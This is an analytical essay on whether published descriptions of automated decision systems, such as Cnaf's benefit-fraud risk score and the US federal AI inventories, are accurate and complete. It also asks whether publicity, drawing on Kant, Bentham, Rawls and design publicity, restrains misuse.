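# Published descriptions of automated decision systems: whether they restrain misuse, and whether they match how the systems work

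## What does it mean for a description to match a system?

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, together with the data and procedures around it. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, pointed out that French administrations have used such systems to calculate taxes and benefits for sixty years. Newer systems match applicants to university places or predict something about a person from past cases. Companies also use them, for example to set credit limits or sort job applications. The operator is the agency or company that uses a system and is responsible for it. The vendor is the organization that built the software, which may be a different one.

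Many operators publish descriptions of their systems, and some have to. A description is anything an operator publishes or hands over to say what a system is for or how it works, from one line on a web page to the full source code. People who argue for publication hope it will make misuse harder, but that depends on the descriptions being true.

### A written rule and a learned model

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", which includes a score that an official only looks at. Simple rules may fall outside it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a program that admits only people aged 18 or over, where the regulations clearly set that limit. This exclusion doesn't help in judging whether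 descriptions are true, because a program can also get an age limit wrong. But the program is a good example of a rule-based system. Somebody wrote the rule down before the program existed, the program compares a date of birth with today's date, and one sentence can describe it completely.

A learned model takes longer to describe. Cnaf, the French family benefits fund, pays 13.8 million households a month and wants to find those it has overpaid. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* publicly describes the risk score it uses to do this. Staff took 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random and marked those with overpayments that totalled at least €600 and lasted at least six months. About 18% of the files were marked. Staff then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each characteristic of a household a weight, with the weights chosen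 to reproduce the marks as closely as possible.

Cnaf publishes the weights as odds ratios. In the part of the model that covers the months before the state began to prefill income declarations, a household that receives more than €250 a month in in-work benefit has an odds ratio of 2.7, compared with a household that receives none. If its odds of a large overpayment would otherwise be 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), they become 2.7 to 4 (about 40%). The 2.7 came from the data, not from a decision by anyone at Cnaf, so a description of this system has to cover the data and the choice of target as well as the formula.

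### What operators publish, and who reads it

Canadian departments under the directive must release an impact assessment before a system goes live, notify the people it affects, explain decisions, and report on how well the system works. They must also release source code that the government owns, with exceptions for secrecy, and for systems with larger effects they publish an expert review or a summary of one. Across countries and companies, the usual items are these:

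| Item | Typical content | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | The aim that the operator says the system serves | People whom the decisions affect, journalists, legislators |
| Register entry | A standard form in a public list of systems | The general public, campaigners, academics |
| Technical documentation | Data, target, method, known limits | Auditors, regulators, the operator's own engineers |
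| Source code | The program text, sometimes with the weights | Programmers, researchers, experts in a lawsuit |
| Test results | Error rates, differences between groups | Statisticians, regulators, ethics committees |
| Explanation of one decision | The reasons for an outcome and how to contest it | The person concerned, an adviser, an appeal body |

Some items have more than one audience. Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) explains that the British government designed its register entry in two tiers, a short one for non-experts and a detailed one for civil society organisations, academics and the media. Few people read all six items, so someone who relies on the statement of purpose will probably never notice if the code contradicts it.

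### Five things a description may be about

A description may concern any of the following:

1. the purpose of the system;
2. the rule, meaning the criteria and weights that turn a case into an outcome;
3. the code that programmers wrote to apply the rule;
4. the deployed system, which is the version that produces real decisions, with its settings and live data;
5. the use that people make of its output.

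Different people usually settle these at different times, and each step down the list can go wrong.

The same purpose can be turned into different rules. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020), whose title refers to publishing a system's goal, rules and results, gives the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing. The airline may count a customer as lost after a year without revenue, or only after a year without revenue and without flights. Someone who flies only on free tickets is lost under the first rule but not the second. Cnaf's score has a similar gap between purpose and rule. In April 2026 Cnaf listed finding money that recipients are owed among its aims, but staff fitted the formula to overpayments alone. Cnaf's technical account gives their reason, which is that after two years about 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected,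 compared with 10% of underpayments. A reader of both texts can weigh that reason, but someone who read only the April statement would not know that the formula differs from the stated aim.

Programmers can then make mistakes when they turn the rule into code. A machine-checked proof that the code follows its specification would rule out these mistakes, but no others. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, describes a storage program whose specification never stated that the program must store the values clients supply, and whose tests used predictable values. Proving that the code met this specification would not have added the missing requirement or made the tests resemble real use.

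The simplest mismatch between published code and a deployed system occurs when the code belongs to a different version. On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the source code for the model it had just put into service. According to *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations, Cnaf had still not handed over the code of the previous model. A household cannot use the new code to answer questions about its 2025 score.

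Whether a description matches a system also depends on what people do with the output. Cnaf's inspectors receive a list of files with the highest scores at the top, though they also consider other information and plan their routes. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, gives two figures on how closely inspectors follow the list, both apparently for the old model. Inspectors check almost all of the top 1% of files, yet 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more go unchecked for a year. Both can be true if far more than 1% of files score 0.9 or more, or if checks often happen more than a year later. The working group read the 37% as a sign that decisions are not automatic, while La Quadrature du Net cites the near-exhaustive checks as evidence that the score is decisive.

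Any two of the five can therefore fail to match. For example, at least one step lies between the purpose and the deployed system, and if one such step fails while the others hold, the two no longer match. Two failures can also cancel out. If clerks know of a bug and correct its results by hand, the rule and the use agree although the code is wrong. So when an operator calls a description accurate, the claim means little unless it is clear which of the five the description is about.

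### True, and complete enough

A description is faithful if its statements are true of the system in use and it omits nothing that would change a reader's judgement of the system. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets a similar standard for the information that operators provide, which should be "correct, complete, and representative". It adds that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies.

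Cnaf's working group ran into a mild case of this. Its members saw a chart of how often various groups appear among the top 5% of scores. The chart correctly showed that single-parent families made up 43% under the old model, but inspectors concentrate on the top 1%, where the share was 49%. The second figure is more useful for knowing whom Cnaf inspects, and the working group asked for the top 1% to be added.

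Redaction can make a description nearly useless without making any of it false. When La Quadrature du Net first obtained source code for the score, Cnaf had hidden almost all the variable names. Explanations of single decisions can mislead more subtly. A letter may correctly name the fact that would have changed the outcome but, as Loi and colleagues object, leave out why the operator judges people by that fact at all. The letter also won't mention race if the system uses postcode as a proxy for it.

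A description is complete if nothing it omits would change a reader's judgement. It should not include everything because, as Cobbe and colleagues also warn, too much information can hide what matters. Faithfulness therefore depends partly on the reader, since a summary that serves a claimant well may be inadequate for a statistician. There seems to be no clean way to avoid this, and honest operators will sometimes misjudge what their readers would care about.

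### An invented example: housing benefit

Suppose a city's housing office uses a program to decide applications for housing benefit. On its web page, the office makes three claims: the program refuses any household with a net income of €1,500 a month or more, it does not use the applicant's address, and the office uses the result to decide applications. At first, this description matches the system. The program applies only the income threshold, using figures from the tax office, and clerks pay or refuse the benefit according to the result.

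Suppose instead that the program had always had a second test that refused households with savings above €10,000. This is an omission. Every statement on the page is still true, but a household with €1,200 a month and €12,000 in savings would read it and expect the money. One refusal below the income threshold is enough to show that something is missing. Someone would need either a fair number of such cases, with the savings known, or a look at the code to find out what it is.

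If the program had no savings test but the programmer had picked the wrong field, it might compare gross income with the threshold instead of net income. It would then refuse a household with €1,700 gross and €1,400 net. From outside, this coding error would look the same as the omission. Someone reading the code could find it if they knew which field held which figure. Other errors are harder to catch by testing. If the programmer had written "more than 1,500" instead of "1,500 or more", only households with exactly €1,500 would get the wrong answer, and thousands of test applications might not include one.

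Drift is a growing gap between a description and a system that opens because the system, its data or its use changed and the description did not. If the tax office begins to count child maintenance as income in the second year, the code and the page stay the same, so comparing them would reveal nothing, and somebody has to watch the data. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021) proposes a chi-square test between the data that developers trained a model on and the data it now receives, and the same test works here. If 20% of applicants used to have incomes at or above the threshold, the office should expect about 200 in the next thousand. If it finds 260, the test takes the squared difference between the actual and expected numbers in each group, at or above the threshold and below it, divides it by the expected number, and adds the results: 3,600/200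 + 3,600/800 = 22.5. Chance alone would push the sum above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so something has changed, but the test cannot identify the cause. It could be the new definition of income, or perhaps rising rents have led better-off people to apply.

Drift can last for years. Cnaf built its previous model on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it from late 2019 until January 2026. Cnaf says the model did not reflect the 2019 reform of in-work benefit or the 2021 reform of housing aid. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises static documents because their authors assess a system once and do not keep monitoring how it performs in use.

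The city can put the output to a new use without changing the program or its data. Its fraud team asks for a list of applicants whose income came within €50 of the threshold, and sends inspectors to their homes. The program works as before, so no test of the software could reveal the change. Revealing it requires a record of who receives the output, a staff member who discloses it, or tenants who compare their experiences. Under the Government of Canada's guide, a department that uses an existing system for a different service must treat it as new and assess it again.

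A description can also be deliberately false. Suppose the managers have the program refuse applicants from one district but leave the published statement about addresses unchanged. Pairs of test applications that differ only in the address would expose the refusals, but they would not prove that the managers lied, because a coding error could produce the same pattern. To prove intent, an investigator needs the managers' instructions, the program's change history or a witness, and usually the legal power to demand them. A dishonest operator can also hand over code that matches the description while running different code.

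### Faithful and unfair

The office could make its page accurate by announcing that it refuses everyone from that district, but its system would be no less discriminatory. Applying a rule consistently does not make it less discriminatory either, since, as Loi and colleagues note, an employer can filter job candidates by home address with perfect consistency.

The lawsuit over Cnaf's score, before France's highest administrative court, is largely about this difference. Cnaf states in its public account that the score by nature selects low-income households more than well-off ones, and defends this as necessary for finding overpayments, since many of the benefits depend on income. The claimants quote a similar passage from Cnaf's defence and call the effect it describes indirect discrimination. In La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), they welcomed the release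 of the code, but they continued with the case. On this point, the two sides agree about what the system does but dispute whether it is legal.

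## How could publishing a description restrain what a system is used for?

Cnaf and its critics can argue about whether the score is legal because both sides know roughly what it does. People who favour publication usually hope it will also restrain how systems are used. They think an operator that has to publish a system's purpose will avoid purposes it could not defend in public. Philosophers made the same argument about governments long before automated decision systems existed, and they also found many of its weaknesses.

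### Purposes that depend on secrecy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could stop going to war, Immanuel Kant proposed a test for maxims, the principles that people act on. Acting on a maxim is wrong if the maxim affects other people's rights and is incompatible with being made public. One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one because it divides the large state's territory. If the large state announced this maxim, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took the need for secrecy as a sign that the plan was unjust.

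The managers of the invented housing office secretly have their program refuse applicants from one district. This fails the test because they would probably face protests and a lawsuit if they announced it. The rule that excludes households with incomes of €1,500 a month or more passes, since it works just as well when everyone knows about it.

However, Kant called the test negative, meaning that it can show that a maxim is wrong but not that it is right. He also noted that a power strong enough to ignore opposition has no need to hide its plans. A housing office that no court or voter could stop might announce its ban on the district and keep enforcing it.

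The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes two further problems. Some innocent plans need secrecy. A raid on the mafia would fail if police announced the date, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The result also depends on how generally the maxim is worded. Police can publish "we keep the dates of raids secret" even though they can't publish "we will raid this address on Tuesday".

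A stated purpose has to be specific before it can restrain anyone. The legal philosopher David Luban described a similar problem. Suppose the true goal of the courts were peace, and they achieved it best when people believed the goal was justice. The courts could not publish this without undermining it, but they could publish a vaguer maxim, that one legitimate goal may sometimes be hidden behind another. An operator can be vague in the same way. If the housing office says only that its program exists "to improve housing services", the ban on the district does not clearly contradict that purpose.

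Kant's test is also a thought experiment, so an official could carry it out without publishing anything. Luban thought this was not enough in practice, and argued that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will have to withstand it. Zinkin (2016) goes further and argues that Kant's moral philosophy includes a duty not to keep one's maxims secret.

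The idea that publishing a description restrains misuse assumes that the public can judge what it reads. Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) contrasts this assumption with an older view, which he traces to Plato and Machiavelli, that governments need lies and secrecy. In reply to people who think leaders know best, Luban argues that unless a society's way of selecting leaders favours wise people, officials may be just as ignorant as the public, so the public's ignorance is no reason to prefer officials' secret plans.

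### An audience that can do something

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted officials' conduct to actually be made public. In *On Publicity*, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy". He assumed that officials pursue their own pleasure like everyone else, so a constitution has to give them reasons to behave well. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* describes the "Public Opinion Tribunal", which Bentham expected to provide those reasons. The tribunal was a useful fiction, with no organization or fixed membership, made up of anyone in the world who took an interest in what officials did. Publicity was its only immediate means of influencing them.

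Two other parts of Bentham's constitution gave publicity some force. Officials had a legal duty to produce the information that the tribunal of public opinion needed, and the electors could dismiss officials and order their trial for misconduct. Bentham allowed exceptions for national security, but he wanted independent scrutiny of them so that officials could not use them to hide oppression. He also favoured secret ballots in elections, because an open vote exposes voters to pressure from private interests.

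Bentham's follower John Stuart Mill thought that publicity would restrain officials even if the public judging them was not very competent. Officials would have to decide in advance what they would say "if called to account", and they would drop some plans as a result. The political theorist Jon Elster called a related effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A politician who speaks in public hides selfish motives behind general reasons, then has to stick to those reasons or look opportunistic, and may eventually come to believe them.

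The evidence for Elster's effect is mixed. In a study by Daniel Naurin, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, industry lobbyists in the European Union used more self-interested arguments in public than in private. Nina Eliasoph found a similar pattern among activists. These studies make it risky to assume that public statements improve anyone's motives. They are weaker evidence about operators, who may avoid writing down an indefensible purpose simply because someone could use the document against them.

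### Rules that people can know and check

For the American political philosopher John Rawls, publicity was a condition on principles of justice themselves. They should be able to serve as a public standard, which requires three things:

1. the principles must not depend for their success on people being ignorant of them;
2. people must be able to find out what the principles demand of them;
3. people must be able to verify, at least roughly and overall, whether others comply.

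Littering shows what "overall" means here. Anyone can see from the streets how well people obey the rule against littering, without knowing who dropped what.

Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but extending his condition to a benefits program seems natural. The housing office's income threshold meets the condition because it works when people know about it, applicants can compare it with their income, and an auditor can check refusals against tax records. The secret ban on a district does not meet it, because the ban would not work if people knew about it.

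The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people can follow a principle in good faith even if nobody can measure how well they do it. During the Second World War, people in Britain felt obliged to "do their bit", although no one could have said exactly how much that was. One reply is that verification matters more when the burdens on people are large relative to the benefits. Losing its rent money is a large burden for a household, so the household would probably need more than the housing office's good faith.

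### Design publicity

Unlike these writers, Loi and colleagues explain what the operator of a learned model should publish. Their account of design publicity has four parts, and they illustrate the first three with a stadium whose owners are deciding whether to install face recognition at the entrance.

The first part is *value transparency*. The owners publish the system's goals, which are to prevent a terrorist attack and also to be reliable, be fair and avoid too much disruption. Where it isn't obvious, they should explain why a goal is valuable and for whom. The system's designers and the people who decide to use it should have the same goal. Otherwise, it is unclear who is accountable for what the system does.

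*Translation transparency* means publishing how someone turned these goals into something a computer can calculate. In the example, the vendor explains that the system extracts facial features from people at the entrance and compares them with a database of pictures of terrorists. The vendor must also say how the system weighs letting in a terrorist against turning away an innocent spectator. This vendor counts the two errors as equally bad and trains the system to minimize total errors. The vendor takes fairness to mean that both error rates are equal across legally defined race and gender groups.

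The choice of how to count errors matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one setting of the system would let in one terrorist and turn away four innocent people, while another would let in no terrorists and turn away ten innocent people. The first makes five errors and the second makes ten, so a system built to minimize total errors would use the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second, but they can object only if the vendor has told them how the system counts errors.

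For *performance transparency*, the vendor publishes the results using measures that match the translation, namely overall accuracy and the error rates for each group. The vendor also describes the training and test data. A system may do badly if its training data included few faces of some ethnicity, or if it only works well in good light. It also matters whether the vendor tested the system in conditions like those at the stadium.

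These three parts concern the design. The fourth, *consistency transparency*, is proof that the operator applies the same rules to everyone once the system is in use. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses software to allocate a scarce life-saving treatment at random. When the head physician's son needs the treatment, the person in charge ignores the software and gives it to him. The design was fair, but the hospital did not apply it consistently. Retraining a model can also break consistency, because the same person might then get a different result. For high-stakes decisions, Loi and colleagues want operators to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance. They believe that a technical proof of consistency is feasible even when nobody can understand the rule.

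Operators have to declare their choices and expose themselves to criticism, but they don't have to convince everyone. In the stadium example, almost every choice is open to criticism. Security experts may say that letting in a terrorist is far worse than turning away a spectator, and campaigners may find racial bias in how the database was compiled. Design publicity therefore relies on critics, much as Bentham's constitution did.

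The owners could also misuse the stadium system by adding the faces of journalists they dislike to its database. Most of the published description would still be true, because the software would compare faces as before, with the same error rates and the same rule for everyone. Only the stated goal and the description of the database would be false, and someone would have to inspect the database to find out.

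### Why reasons for one decision are not enough

Many transparency proposals focus on the person a decision affects. A common form is the counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have received the loan if your income had been €200 higher." This can help someone who wants to apply again, but Loi and colleagues argue that it cannot justify the system, because it leaves out why the lender judges people by income at all.

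Some important facts about a system also appear only when many decisions are compared. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 5 out of 100 reliable applicants from one group and 20 out of 100 from another. All 25 might receive letters that correctly give income as the reason, but no letter would show that reliable applicants from the second group were four times as likely to be refused.

Explanations can also mislead in the opposite direction. A lender may use race to make error rates more equal across groups. A letter showing that an applicant of a different race would have received the loan would then look like evidence of plain discrimination. Readers can't tell from the letter whether this use of race is acceptable.

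Loi and colleagues conclude that if a system pursues justifiable goals, achieves them to a justifiable degree and treats everyone consistently, then all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They base this on Rawls's idea that just institutions produce just results when applied impartially. On this view, a system can be justified in refusing parole to a prisoner who would never have reoffended. The argument against making an exception for the prisoner is that everyone else could ask for the same one, and the system would then no longer achieve its goals.

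This is hard on the prisoner, and people who think justice requires attention to each individual will not accept it. Even for those who do accept it, the justification fails if the published goal is a pretence, and it fails for every decision the system makes, including the correct ones.

### Four ways publication could restrain an operator

The arguments so far mix several effects. These are worth separating because they depend on different conditions, and a false description damages some more than others.

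Some systems are never built because nobody wants to defend their purpose. This effect, which Mill described, depends on the operator expecting to have to state the real purpose, in some detail, to people whose disapproval matters. An operator who is willing to lie can keep the purpose and publish a false one, so the effect works best on people who are fairly honest or at least fear exposure. There is also no record of the systems that managers decided not to propose.

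A published statement also creates a standard that the operator can breach. Once the housing office has said that its program ignores addresses, a critic of the ban on a district can call the statement false as well as calling the ban unfair. Published rules for AI models can serve as a standard in the same way. The standard is useful even if the operator lied, because critics can hold the false statement against it. But the statement must be precise enough to be false, there must be a dated copy that the operator cannot quietly edit, and somebody must be able to impose a consequence.

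People affected by a decision can use a published description to contest it. If the description says that an income threshold applies to net income, a tenant can show that the office used gross income. To do this, the tenant has to know that a program was involved, understand the description, obtain the facts of the case and have somewhere to appeal. False descriptions do the most harm when people rely on them to contest decisions. If the office hides a savings test, a tenant who was refused because of their savings may spend months trying to prove their income.

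Finally, overseers can use descriptions to decide which systems to examine. An auditor who has time to examine only five of two hundred systems might pick those that affect the poorest people or use the most sensitive data. Even a bad description helps, because it shows that the system exists. The auditor still needs access to the system and enough staff to examine it. An operator who knows how auditors choose can also make a dangerous system sound routine.

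### When a lie still pays

A small model with invented numbers shows how far fear of exposure can go. An operator gains an amount G from a hidden purpose and publishes a false description to conceal it. With probability p, someone exposes the falsehood and the operator suffers a sanction S. The expected sanction is p times S. If the operator only compares costs and benefits, and doesn't mind risk, publication deters the hidden purpose only if

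pS > G.

If the hidden purpose is worth €250,000 and the sanction is €1 million, the probability of a sanction, p, must be above 25% for the expected sanction to exceed the gain. Suppose there is a 40% chance that anyone examines the system, a 50% chance that the examiner finds the problem, and a 50% chance that a sanction follows. Multiplying these gives p = 10%, so the expected sanction is only €100,000 and lying about the purpose is still profitable.

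Better tests alone would not deter the lie. If examiners found every problem, p would rise to 20% and the expected sanction to €200,000, which is still less than the gain from lying. If they also examined every system, p would be 50% and the expected sanction €500,000, which is more than the gain. Alternatively, lawmakers could leave p at 10% and raise the sanction above €2.5 million. The sanction need not be a fine, and for a public agency it might be the dismissal of a manager or the loss of an election. The gain might not be money either, in which case the same comparison applies but is harder to make in practice.

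Operators can also lower p by writing vague descriptions. If an operator states only that its program "supports housing services", nobody can show that the statement is false, so p falls to roughly zero and no sanction for false descriptions, however large, would make a difference. Kant's vague maxims raise the same problem. This suggests that operators should not decide how specific a description has to be.

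The model also shows why deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes. When the programmer compared gross rather than net income with the threshold, the office gained nothing, so G is zero and any chance of a sanction satisfies the inequality. The description stays false because nobody at the office knows about the error, and a larger fine would not change that. The same is true of drift that nobody has noticed.

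For honest mistakes, a duty to test systems and correct descriptions is likely to do more good than the threat of a fine. A fine for every false description, honest or not, might persuade operators to check their systems if a check costs less than the loss they expect without it. If the office thinks there is a 5% chance that its description is wrong, and the expected sanction for a wrong description is €100,000, its expected loss is €5,000. It would not pay €20,000 for a check to avoid that, and might well decide to publish less.

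### Seeing without understanding or power

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), argue that people who can look inside a system may not understand it, and even if they do, they may have no power to change it. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, cites them for the point that transparency is a social process tied to power, not just a neutral transfer of information.

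Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, say that a system is transparent only when a particular audience can get relevant, understandable information that is sufficient for a particular purpose. A file of model weights does not make a system transparent to a tenant who needs to decide whether to appeal, though it might to a statistician. Publication by itself removes only the first of the three sources of opacity they distinguish, which are secrecy, readers' lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts may be unable to understand.

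The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr draw a related distinction in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) between "fishbowl transparency," which lets the public see what happens inside government, and "reasoned transparency," which requires the government to give reasons for its actions. They think agencies can often give adequate reasons for using a learned model without revealing everything about it. The first two parts of design publicity are largely such reasons.

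Reasons are easier to read than code, but they are also easier to make up. A housing office could justify its income threshold well and never mention that its system also uses the claimant's district. So it makes sense to give claimants reasons, and to give auditors enough access to the system to test whether those reasons are true.

None of this answers Ananny and Crawford's point about power, and they are right. A tenant with nowhere to appeal can only be better informed about the refusal, however well the office explains itself. Bentham would probably have agreed, since he gave the electors the power to dismiss officials as well as the right to read about them.

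### Openness and deception

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may do little to limit deception, because people who know the public will read what they write may shade the truth. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found some support for this in central banks, where experts concerned about their careers were less likely to voice dissent when the minutes of their meetings might become public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that officials under freedom of information laws may move sensitive discussions from paper to conversation. Engineers might similarly stop recording their doubts about a model if they expected those doubts to appear in a newspaper.

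Elster's advice on writing constitutions suggests a partial answer. He recommended that committees discuss drafts in secret, so that people could think aloud, and that the full assembly then debate them in public, so that people would still have to defend the result. An operator could likewise keep early technical discussions confidential and publish the final purpose, rule and test results. Auditors would need access to the confidential discussions, because any doubts raised there would otherwise stay hidden.

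The more basic reply to O'Neill is that a public lie is easier to attack than silence, because critics can compare it with the facts. But publishing a description only helps in this way if someone makes the comparison. I think her objection is decisive against a policy of publishing descriptions and never checking them.

Even checking whether descriptions are accurate could backfire. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), a paper on international relations, argues that publicizing states' violations of international rules can weaken those rules, partly because it shows everyone how common violations are. The analogy between states and housing offices is loose, but if an audit found that half of all published descriptions were false and no one faced consequences, careful operators might see less reason to keep theirs accurate.

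### Transparency as manipulation

Another objection is that even true descriptions can serve the operator at the reader's expense. Klenk discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Wang, whose example is the FICO credit score. More than 90% of American lenders use this score, and information about what goes into it is public. People learn that they should pay their bills on time, and gradually come to see the standards behind the score as natural and necessary. According to Wang, they stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair, and lenders profit from their good behaviour. Wang calls this manipulation because it exploits a vulnerability.

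Klenk thinks the conclusion may be right but the reason is wrong. Following norms and treating them as objective is an ordinary human trait, and it is hard to see why it should count as a vulnerability. He proposes instead that transparency becomes manipulative when an operator uses it without caring whether it reveals reasons to people. For example, a lender would be using transparency manipulatively if it published tips on credit scores only because they make customers more profitable, even if every tip were true.

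Klenk leaves open whether disclosure really makes people less critical, so the objection describes a risk rather than an established effect. It also supports changing how descriptions are published more than it supports secrecy. Under value transparency, a lender would have to say for whom the score is valuable, and people are less likely to mistake a score for a neutral measure of character if the lender says it serves lenders' profits. An indifferent lender could make the same statement, and readers would not be able to see its motives, though they could still check whether the description gives reasons.

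### People who game the rules

Operators often have a more practical worry, which Hayes and colleagues mention as one reason for secrecy, that people who know how a system works may manipulate it. Rawls's condition would count heavily against any system that works only while people are ignorant of it, but the example of the police raid shows that some secrecy is reasonable.

The risk in publishing a system's rules depends largely on what people can change in response, and whether the change defeats the system's purpose. If borrowers pay their bills on time to improve their credit scores, lenders get what they wanted. If tenants work fewer hours to get below €1,500 a month, the threshold is discouraging work, but that is a problem with the threshold, which applicants need to know anyway. Lying about income would be more serious, but publication makes little difference to that when the figures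 come from the tax office. However, if a fraud team publishes that it never inspects claims below €300, it can expect many claims just under that amount.

In a case like the last one, the operator can publish the principle and withhold the detail. American law has an extreme form of this, the "Glomar response", in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that such a practice can be compatible with publicity if the permitted grounds for secrecy are open to public discussion and there are checks on their use. A fraud team could similarly publish its purpose, its data and its error rates, state that it withholds the threshold, and show the threshold to an independent auditor.

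Keeping a threshold secret prevents claimants from contesting it. Operators also have a motive to exaggerate the danger of gaming. Cnaf has good reason to worry about gaming, yet it publishes the weights of its risk score. When another agency says it cannot disclose as much, the auditor should examine that claim as well as the threshold, much as Bentham wanted independent scrutiny of appeals to national security.

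## How complete and accurate are public registers, and do they change anything?

Public registers put the argument for publicity into practice by requiring officials to publish what each automated system is for. Supporters hoped that people would learn that a system was in use and then demand answers about it. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, covers more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, including early registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki, Ontario and several French cities. The three organizations noted that few researchers had systematically studied how such policies worked in practice.

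Researchers and auditors know a fair amount about what registers contain, but much less about their effects. A register may omit a system, describe it too vaguely, or describe it incorrectly. Readers can spot a vague entry themselves, but to find a missing or incorrect one they need another source, such as an internal list, a leaked manual or an auditor's survey. Outsiders have probably found only some of the missing and incorrect entries.

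### The American inventories

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. A 2020 executive order introduced the inventories, and Congress later required them by law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, sets the rules and combines the lists. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Some of these uses shape decisions about people, such as those in benefits processing, but many are chatbots, translation tools or scientific software. A simple rule like the housing office's income threshold would probably not appear, because few people would call it AI.

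The totals are a poor guide to how much AI the government uses. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and this rise made up more than a quarter of the whole government's increase. A NASA spokeswoman told the technology news site FedScoop that the agency had not changed its strategy or its actual use much. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA had started to report research and development uses it previously left out.

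### Missing entries

Some gaps are deliberate. The combined inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, the Department of Justice says its list is incomplete because legal restrictions prevent it from sharing some information. Brookings says the inventories also do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that the Trump administration set up in 2025.

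Other gaps are harder to justify. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the country's border and immigration agencies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department's internal auditor, its inspector general, found 66 AI uses that DHS had listed in its internal inventory but kept out of the public one without a formal justification. DHS may still have had good reasons for omitting some of them.

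Agencies can also be late to list a system. Mobile Fortify is an app that immigration agents use to identify people by comparing their faces and fingerprints with government records. DHS says agents first used it in May 2025, but the department did not list it in that summer's disclosure and first did so in January 2026, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* shows. By then the news site 404 Media had revealed the app. OMB requires an update only once a year, so an agency can follow the rules and still use a new system on the public for months before listing it.

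This evidence doesn't show what share of systems the registers omit, because that requires a count of the systems that exist. The Netherlands Court of Audit produced such a count in 2024 for *Focus on AI in central government* by asking 70 government organizations what they used. They reported 433 AI systems, and only about 5% were in the national algorithm register. Some of the systems were still experiments, and the law did not yet require agencies to register them. Even so, the register would have badly misled anyone who took it as a complete list of the government's AI.

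In the United Kingdom, central government departments have to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the two-tier format that the British government designed in 2021. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), found only 33 records by January 2025. That looks very low for a whole government, but there is no total count of the systems departments use to compare it with.

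The systems missing from a register also matter. In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers as a model for other cities. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the two cities had listed a limited number of systems, and that such registers make AI look ordinary and uncontroversial even though governments have already done serious harm with it in welfare administration. They called this "ethics theater". Both registers were new, and the cities could add to them. But if operators choose what to include, a register can grow for years without listing anything controversial. The criticism therefore still applies to any register that nobody compares with an independent list.

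### Vague entries

In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found that descriptions in the American inventory are usually one sentence long and rarely more than a paragraph. One of their examples is a system the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct". Prisons have used statistics to assign security levels for decades, so this could be a modest update or a serious change. To tell which, a reader would need to know what data the system uses, how accurate it is, and whether staff can overrule it.

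Sanders and Schneier think an officer with a machine translator is better off than one who cannot talk to the person in front of them, and that agencies could responsibly run any of the listed systems. They object that the entries give the public no way to find out whether agencies do.

OMB asks agencies for more detail about "high-impact" uses, those that may seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must describe how they tested the system, assessed and monitored its effects, and let people appeal. According to Brookings, agencies left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025. The figure counts only missing answers, so it doesn't show how many agencies skipped these steps and how many took them but didn't report it.

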